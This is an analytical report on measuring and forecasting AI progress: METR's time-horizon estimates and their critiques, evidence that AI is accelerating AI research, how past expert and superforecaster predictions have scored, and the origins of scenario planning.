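The two hours in an AI's two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office could find such a model dependable for some jobs and useless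 for others of the same length.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR's January 2026 revision gives doubling times for both the old and new task collections, so readers can separate faster progress from a change of tasks. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR reported them.

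| Models released since | Doubling time on the original 170 tasks | Doubling time on the revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth was faster in recent years on both collections of tasks. But for the same period since 2023, the revision shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. Estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had re-estimated fewer models, and it thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. An analyst who compared the January figure with the previous year's would have mistaken part of the revision's effect for faster progress.

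In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days in the table. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show a slowdown, but they are also poor evidence that the doubling time is still shrinking. Comparing the time horizons themselves would be just as misleading. A leading model had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and an increase to 27 hours in nine months would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months. But the February estimate came from a collection that was running out of tasks hard enough to challenge the best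 models.

Estimates are least stable for the newest models. In a March research note, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Recent models largely determine the recent slope, so such an error can make growth look faster or slower than it is.

### What the critics dispute

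METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a single curve for all the AI systems that could bend to fit the data. To test it, they repeatedly set aside groups of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on those set aside. Both versions of their curve did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI.

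Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. Their results are more worrying for extending the trend beyond the tasks in their data, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be almost equally difficult for AI, a small improvement in ability could multiply the time horizon by four. If difficulty instead rises steeply at that length, the time horizon could stall while AI continues to improve.

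How long the tasks take people is also disputed. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks in its January collection that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals cannot finish is harder than it appears from the times of successful attempts alone.

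Witkin thinks the human times are too long, which would make AI look more capable than it is. METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks, paid people by the hour and gave them projects they had never seen. On real problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all ten times too long, AI would reach each task length about a year later at the recent pace, but the growth rate would be the same. But Witkin argues that the error probably grows with the length of the task. An expert can save hours on a long task but hardly anything on a one-minute task. Suppose one-minute tasks do take a minute, but tasks METR lists at ten hours take the right expert one hour. Progress from one minute to ten hours is 9.2 doublings on METR's scale but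 only 5.9 on the corrected one. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then become 5.6 months, and growth over a year would be about fourfold instead of tenfold.

The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would have the opposite effect. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, an average professional would need even longer for them than METR measured, so AI's true growth would be faster than METR's figure. METR could help settle both questions by having the same specialists attempt short and long tasks in their own fields.

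Witkin also objects that the tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated how closely tasks resembled messy real work, and none of the models they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is a poor guide to current ability, but the gap between tidy and messy work may well remain. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. In a comment published by Transformer, an AI news outlet, Witkin answered that the tests in those fields share the flaws of METR's own, since many of the human completion times are guesses and AI companies train models to do well on the tests.

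Some critics think METR's figures understate progress. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, requiring the same success rate at every task length probably hides how quickly AI is approaching human performance. People, too, fail more often on long projects, so a model could match their performance well before it succeeds half the time.

The METR graph's slope on software tasks held up when ErnestScribbler varied the human completion times, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph cannot be saved seems too strong for that slope. Witkin's criticism is more persuasive against using the graph to predict when AI will do a typical office job.

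### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for acceleration: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics results; and an index from a coding test named WeirdML. It runs hindcasts, fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and mainly comparing their errors over the following six months. The curves range from a straight line, the slowest, to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

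On three of the measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit the data almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

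WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change in pace.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check the answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct results. Progress may not have sped up where checking is slow or people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

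A more basic objection is that "acceleration" may have no clear meaning for AI as a whole. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares benchmarks with thermometers. A one-degree rise means the same thing anywhere on the Celsius scale, but nobody has shown that one more benchmark point, or one more doubling of task length, always represents the same improvement. Institutions can partly avoid this problem by forecasting something specific, as when a regulator asks when AI will complete week-long programming projects without deciding how much "better" that makes it.

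### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that software cannot score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

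Those ratings show a direction but no doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A ministry that wants to know when AI will be able to draft good policy cannot extrapolate from the coding results, and for now has no other trend to use.

AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described AI agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. The agents did this when progress was easy to check, for example when looking for security flaws, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

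Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based estimates and real work at OpenAI, or about five doublings. If both quantities doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag by about 18 months, and planners could shift the trend later by that much. But OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, and the lag would lengthen if that continued. Four months is a short period, so planners should watch whether the difference in growth persists before relying on either rate.

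### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A forecast that extends the trend from human researchers' past work could be too low if AI takes over a growing share of that work. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let METR interview staff and see internal figures on how it trains its models and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the difference.

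The estimate is uncertain, with METR's interval running from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

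The public part of the case relies largely on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. This matters for forecasting because a jump need not happen again. If a quantity used to double every seven months, it would grow sevenfold a year at 1.63 times the old pace and 11-fold at twice the old pace. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see the jump and no later acceleration. Results from unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain.

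If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, tripling software progress through researchers' work alone requires nine times as much work (3 squared). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises the central estimate to about ten.

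Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly confirms it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording and partly because people judge such speed-ups poorly. Cotra's result also depends on the simple formula. If experiments matter more than researchers' time, the required speed-up is larger, and it is harder to believe that AI is producing it.

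Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, since faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release and considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks. Some of the work still depends on people, and the loop will be slower if their part is hard to automate.

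Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

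By the end of November, the company sounded less sure. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but an index only covers progress up to the latest model it includes.

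One company may have better internal models, or may have reorganised its research around them sooner. The two may also be measuring different things. AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much if researchers spend their time deciding what to try and waiting for experiments. On this evidence, planners should take a speed-up at Anthropic seriously but not assume the whole industry has doubled its pace.

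### How far to extend the trend

Past data do not settle whether AI progress will keep its current pace, speed up or slow down. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit METR's results equally well and agree about the past, but their forecasts are very different. How much this matters depends on the lead time. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months. The doublings after it might each take 10% longer than the one before, the same time, or 10% less:

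| Lead time | Growth if each doubling takes 10% longer | Growth if doublings stay at 3.6 months | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.0 times | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 10 times | 14 times |
| 24 months | 41 times | 100 times | 1,400 times |
| 36 months | 150 times | 1,000 times | No finite answer |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Something would have to stop the growth before then, so the formula is no use for forecasting that far ahead. At six months, the three assumptions give almost the same answer.

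For software tasks with checkable results, planners can reasonably extend the trend for about a year. They should use a range of doubling times, such as 3.6 to 7 months, which gives 3.3-fold to 10-fold growth over that year. An agency that would be in serious trouble if AI moved faster could also include the 89-day doubling time from January, which gives about 17-fold growth.

Beyond two years, an extrapolation depends mostly on assumptions that nobody can yet test. The faster pace dates only from about 2024, and extrapolation is especially unreliable when it extends further ahead than the data go back. A planner who needs a figure for 2029 would do better to check the plan against several growth rates, including zero.

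For other kinds of work, planners need evidence from that work. A tax authority that wants AI to handle complaints could give each new model the same hundred past cases and have experienced staff grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. After four or five models, it would have a short trend based on the work it has to make a decision about.

A slowdown would take months to detect. For the best model in METR's January data, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate, so a single estimate could fall below the trend by that factor and still be consistent with it. If progress stopped completely, new models would fall that far behind a 3.6-month doubling trend in a little over four months. If the doubling time instead returned to seven months, falling that far behind would take about nine months. One disappointing release is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. Several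 in a row from different companies would be strong evidence, if the models were tested on the same tasks and many of those tasks were still too hard for them.

Planners should apply the same standard to signs of acceleration. A shorter doubling time is weak evidence if METR has just changed its tasks, and one unusually large model can score above the trend without changing its slope. Faster growth over several releases on fixed tasks would be more convincing, especially if Google DeepMind's index also began to rise faster. If models also began to improve quickly at designing evaluations or choosing research directions, the acceleration would extend beyond work that software can check, and institutions would have to shorten their estimates for many more kinds of job.

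## How forecasts of AI have scored

Extending an AI trend beyond a year or two depends on assumptions that nobody can test yet, so institutions often ask experts and skilled forecasters what to expect. Researchers have started to score these forecasts. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and programming. A few prominent forecasters overestimated AI. Most forecasts about jobs and economic growth are too recent to judge.

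### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They made numerical forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. They finished in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

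Four of those questions measured what AI could do. Three concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

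| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unbiased forecasters overestimate results about as often as they underestimate them, so the probability they assign to a result at least as good as the actual one should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups averaged far below that.

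These four mistakes were related, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If one outcome had made the others almost certain, the implied chance could have been as high as 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results are strong evidence that people underestimated AI in 2022, but weaker evidence that they always do.

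Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come partly from optimism about their own field.

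Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly. A no-change forecast would have done badly on the AI tests, so its good overall score does not justify using it for AI.

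Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change formula but not trend extrapolation. An institution that consults forecasters should therefore ask several of them and combine their answers, though this cannot remove an error that most of them share.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no relationship to people's views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about catastrophe by 2100. A government cannot settle an argument about long-term danger by checking whose recent forecasts were most accurate, at least not with 38 questions, few of them about AI.

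### A monthly panel of experts

In June 2025 the institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Late that year the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more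 than those models combined.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months of the year remained. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

At one doubling every four months, the time horizon would reach 6.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3. These forecasts allow for steady growth from 1.5 hours, but they match the long-run trend and give little weight to the faster growth since 2023, for which METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days.

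On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already accounted for most of the growth the experts had expected for the whole year. Their median forecast would be right only if the best model in December were hardly better than one measured in May.

That looks unlikely. In November METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio applied to the newest models, their 80% time horizon would be about five hours. This estimate is rough because METR's November tasks differ from the earlier ones.

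The panel also forecast when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which is about 1.2 doublings short of eight hours. Their two medians imply that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to between 29 and 39 months. If it stayed at seven months, the time horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027.

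Some experts may have had good reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown. Others may have used the trend for the near date and intuition for the distant one, where exponential growth bias is strongest. An institution can check for this by asking its advisers to forecast the same quantity for two dates and calculating the growth rate between them. An adviser who is surprised by that rate may want to change one of the forecasts.

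### Mathematics and the wording of questions

In 2025 the panel also made forecasts about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Only about 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, meaning that AI could solve, without help, a typical problem that might take a PhD student several days. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier and solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, more than four years before the end of 2030.

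The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts would have been surprised to see this by 2026, because a 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year if every year is equally likely. Even the most optimistic quarter of them gave at least 81%, which is only about 10% a year. A simple tally would still count the experts as right, because they considered the event more likely than not.

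The phrase "substantially assist" matters to this result because a question that required AI to solve a problem alone would have been much harder to satisfy. The wording of another of the panel's questions led to a misreported forecast. The institute originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose "rapid" as the closest description of the world.

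That figure is a forecast of a vote. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they would also be certain that most of the panel would reject it. The institute corrected its report in November 2025 after readers pointed out the problem. A government that had copied the figure into a risk assessment before then would have been relying on a probability that no expert had given.

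### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues began in 2016. They asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, 352 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was almost the same, 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047.

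In the same 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Because the answers depend so much on how the question is framed, either date should be quoted with its question.

In spring 2026, the median expert on the monthly panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050. This looks more cautious than the 2023 survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI differently. Its definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the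 useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Also, many of the panel's experts are economists or policy specialists rather than AI researchers.

Forecasters have recently tended to revise their AI forecasts in the same direction. The panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Experts' average rating rose by 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because if they can tell which way the next revision will go, they should make it now. A run of revisions towards faster progress suggests that forecasters have been too slow to react, although a few surprises in a row can also happen by chance.

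### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Forecasters can also react too strongly. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the year-end 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The March forecast of more than 100 hours followed strong results from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

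METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast and about a quarter of the March one. ErnestScribbler found that earlier data could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the November figure were too low by that much, the true figure would be 62 hours, still well short of 100.

However, the comparison is not a fair test of the March forecast, because METR had added much longer tasks by November. Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like those METR used in March, and doubted that METR could create enough hard ones to measure that performance. The same model might have a longer time horizon on the old kind of task than on the new kind.

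A poll of about a dozen METR staff did well on a similar question. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the year-end figure would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. The November figure is between 16 and 32 hours.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizon would remain a meaningful measure. A project that takes one person a year usually consists of many shorter tasks. An AI system that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and its time horizon would no longer indicate the limit of what it can do. Institutions that base a plan on a forecast of a measure should decide in advance what they will use if that measure stops working.

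### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. Progress fell behind the scenario at first. A commenter on tdo's page noted in August 2025 that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, or about half the predicted rise. One of the project's curves showed the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but it had reached only 1.5 hours by the following April.

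The group's dates moved later and then earlier. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" had been 2030, already later than in the scenario. Around the end of 2025, the group published a new model that predicts when AI will reach a slightly lower standard, the "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, they had moved their medians up to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because of rapid progress in AI agents that write software. In August the group judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

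In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over the best human team working without AI. This standard is more demanding than the automated coder, so Lifland's forecast had moved about five years earlier in less than a year.

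The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

A 4% chance means odds of 24 to 1 against. To make those odds even, new evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. METR's heavily redacted assessment may not be that strong. The original 4% may also have been too low, and Lifland and colleagues are now looking for what their model got wrong. Planners should doubt the speed-up if they trust the old model more than METR, and otherwise doubt the old model.

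The November date rests on several calculations. Extrapolating staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Continuing the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027. The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so for a government considering a slowdown, they are forecasts of what would happen without one.

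How far a forecaster's date has moved in the past year is a rough guide to its uncertainty. A ministry that had built a five-year programme around Lifland's date of 2032 would have found by November that Lifland expected a harder milestone in the programme's second year. Rebuilding the programme around 2027 would be just as risky, because the dates had moved later before they moved earlier.

"AI 2027" has also been less accurate about society than about technology. In August the group said its biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would grow. The survey it used as a measure showed no increase. In the scenario, the Chinese government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

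### Forecasts of the economic effects

Governments often care more about jobs and tax revenue than about AI's test scores. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, while medium-run forecasts from governments and private forecasters are typically 2.0%.

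Karger and colleagues also described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for forecasts in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. Economists expected the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in this scenario, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI.

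Company leaders have predicted much larger effects. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Some economic theorists think growth could accelerate without a clear limit if AI automates both production and research. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

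The survey's assumptions about capability can already be partly tested. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The average economist put the chance of this scenario at almost 39%. Leading models' 50% time horizons on METR's tasks passed a working day in 2026. AI may not have fully met the scenario's standard, because freelance work is messier than METR's tasks and the scenario requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. But on this one measure, economists gave a substantial chance to AI being hardly better in 2030 than it was in 2026.

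Measured effects in late 2026 were much smaller than the gains on tests. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December, cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

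In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, also from November, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Most of the measured boost therefore came from spending on AI rather than from AI making work more productive.

Spending on AI models has grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Customers evidently find the models useful, even if most companies cannot yet see a benefit in their profits.

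### Underestimated capabilities and overestimated effects

These results suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change. The evidence that people underestimate capabilities is good for tasks that can be checked by software or against a fixed answer, and weaker for other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

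The same forecast can be too low by one measure and too high by another. Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores put the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, while the equivalent figure for real work inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes. The expert panel's forecast was 3.4 hours, about an eighth of the first figure and 17 times the second. The panel was forecasting METR's benchmark, which is closer to the first measure, but an official who read the forecast as a prediction about office work would have greatly overestimated what AI could do.

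Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slower than experienced staff. METR also found that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

There is less evidence that people overestimate AI's effects. It comes mainly from "AI 2027" and a few bold public predictions, such as Elon Musk's claim in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Economists' forecasts were modest, and their figures for 2030 and 2050 cannot be scored against profits in 2026. Small effects so far could mean that AI will never have large effects, or that companies need several more years to reorganise around it.

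A ministry can start to distinguish these possibilities by tracking the effects of AI in companies that adopted it early. If these companies have become more productive than similar ones after two or three years, low national figures probably reflect slow adoption. If they have not, better models may not have large effects without other changes. The comparison needs care because companies that adopt new technology early are often already better run.

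Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would settle only part of the disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues found that different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation in experts' long-run economic forecasts than different views of how fast AI would advance.

For example, suppose two economists expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall growth forecasts are 2.15% and 2.6%. Now suppose both give it a 25% chance, but one expects 2.5% growth in that case and the other 8%. Their forecasts are about 2.1% and 3.5%, a gap about three times as large, even though they agree on how likely rapid AI progress is.

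An employment ministry should therefore ask its advisers to estimate how likely AI is to reach a given level by a given date and, separately, how many jobs would change if it did. Once AI reaches that level, the ministry can drop the first estimate and keep testing the second against payroll data.

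## How scenario planning works and whether it improves decisions

An institution whose advisers disagree about AI's abilities and effects can prepare for several futures instead of betting on one forecast. The usual method is scenario planning. Companies and governments have used it for more than half a century, encouraged largely by one success at the oil company Shell. Researchers have run few experiments on whether it improves decisions, and the results are mixed.

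### From nuclear war to the oil market

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, trace scenario planning to the RAND Corporation after the Second World War. RAND's analysts first tried to plan for nuclear war by calculation. The United States had too little nuclear material to arm its ageing bombers, so in one early model the best option was to send them out with no bombs, just to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who later co-wrote *The Year 2000*, instead wrote imaginary case histories to give strategists "ersatz experience" of nuclear war, because nobody had real experience of it.

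Pierre Wack, who worked for Shell in France, tried Kahn's scenario approach on the French energy market. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market to foreign companies. The four combinations only restated uncertainties that managers already knew about. Shell's first global scenarios, in 1971, had the same fault, and top managers could not act on them.

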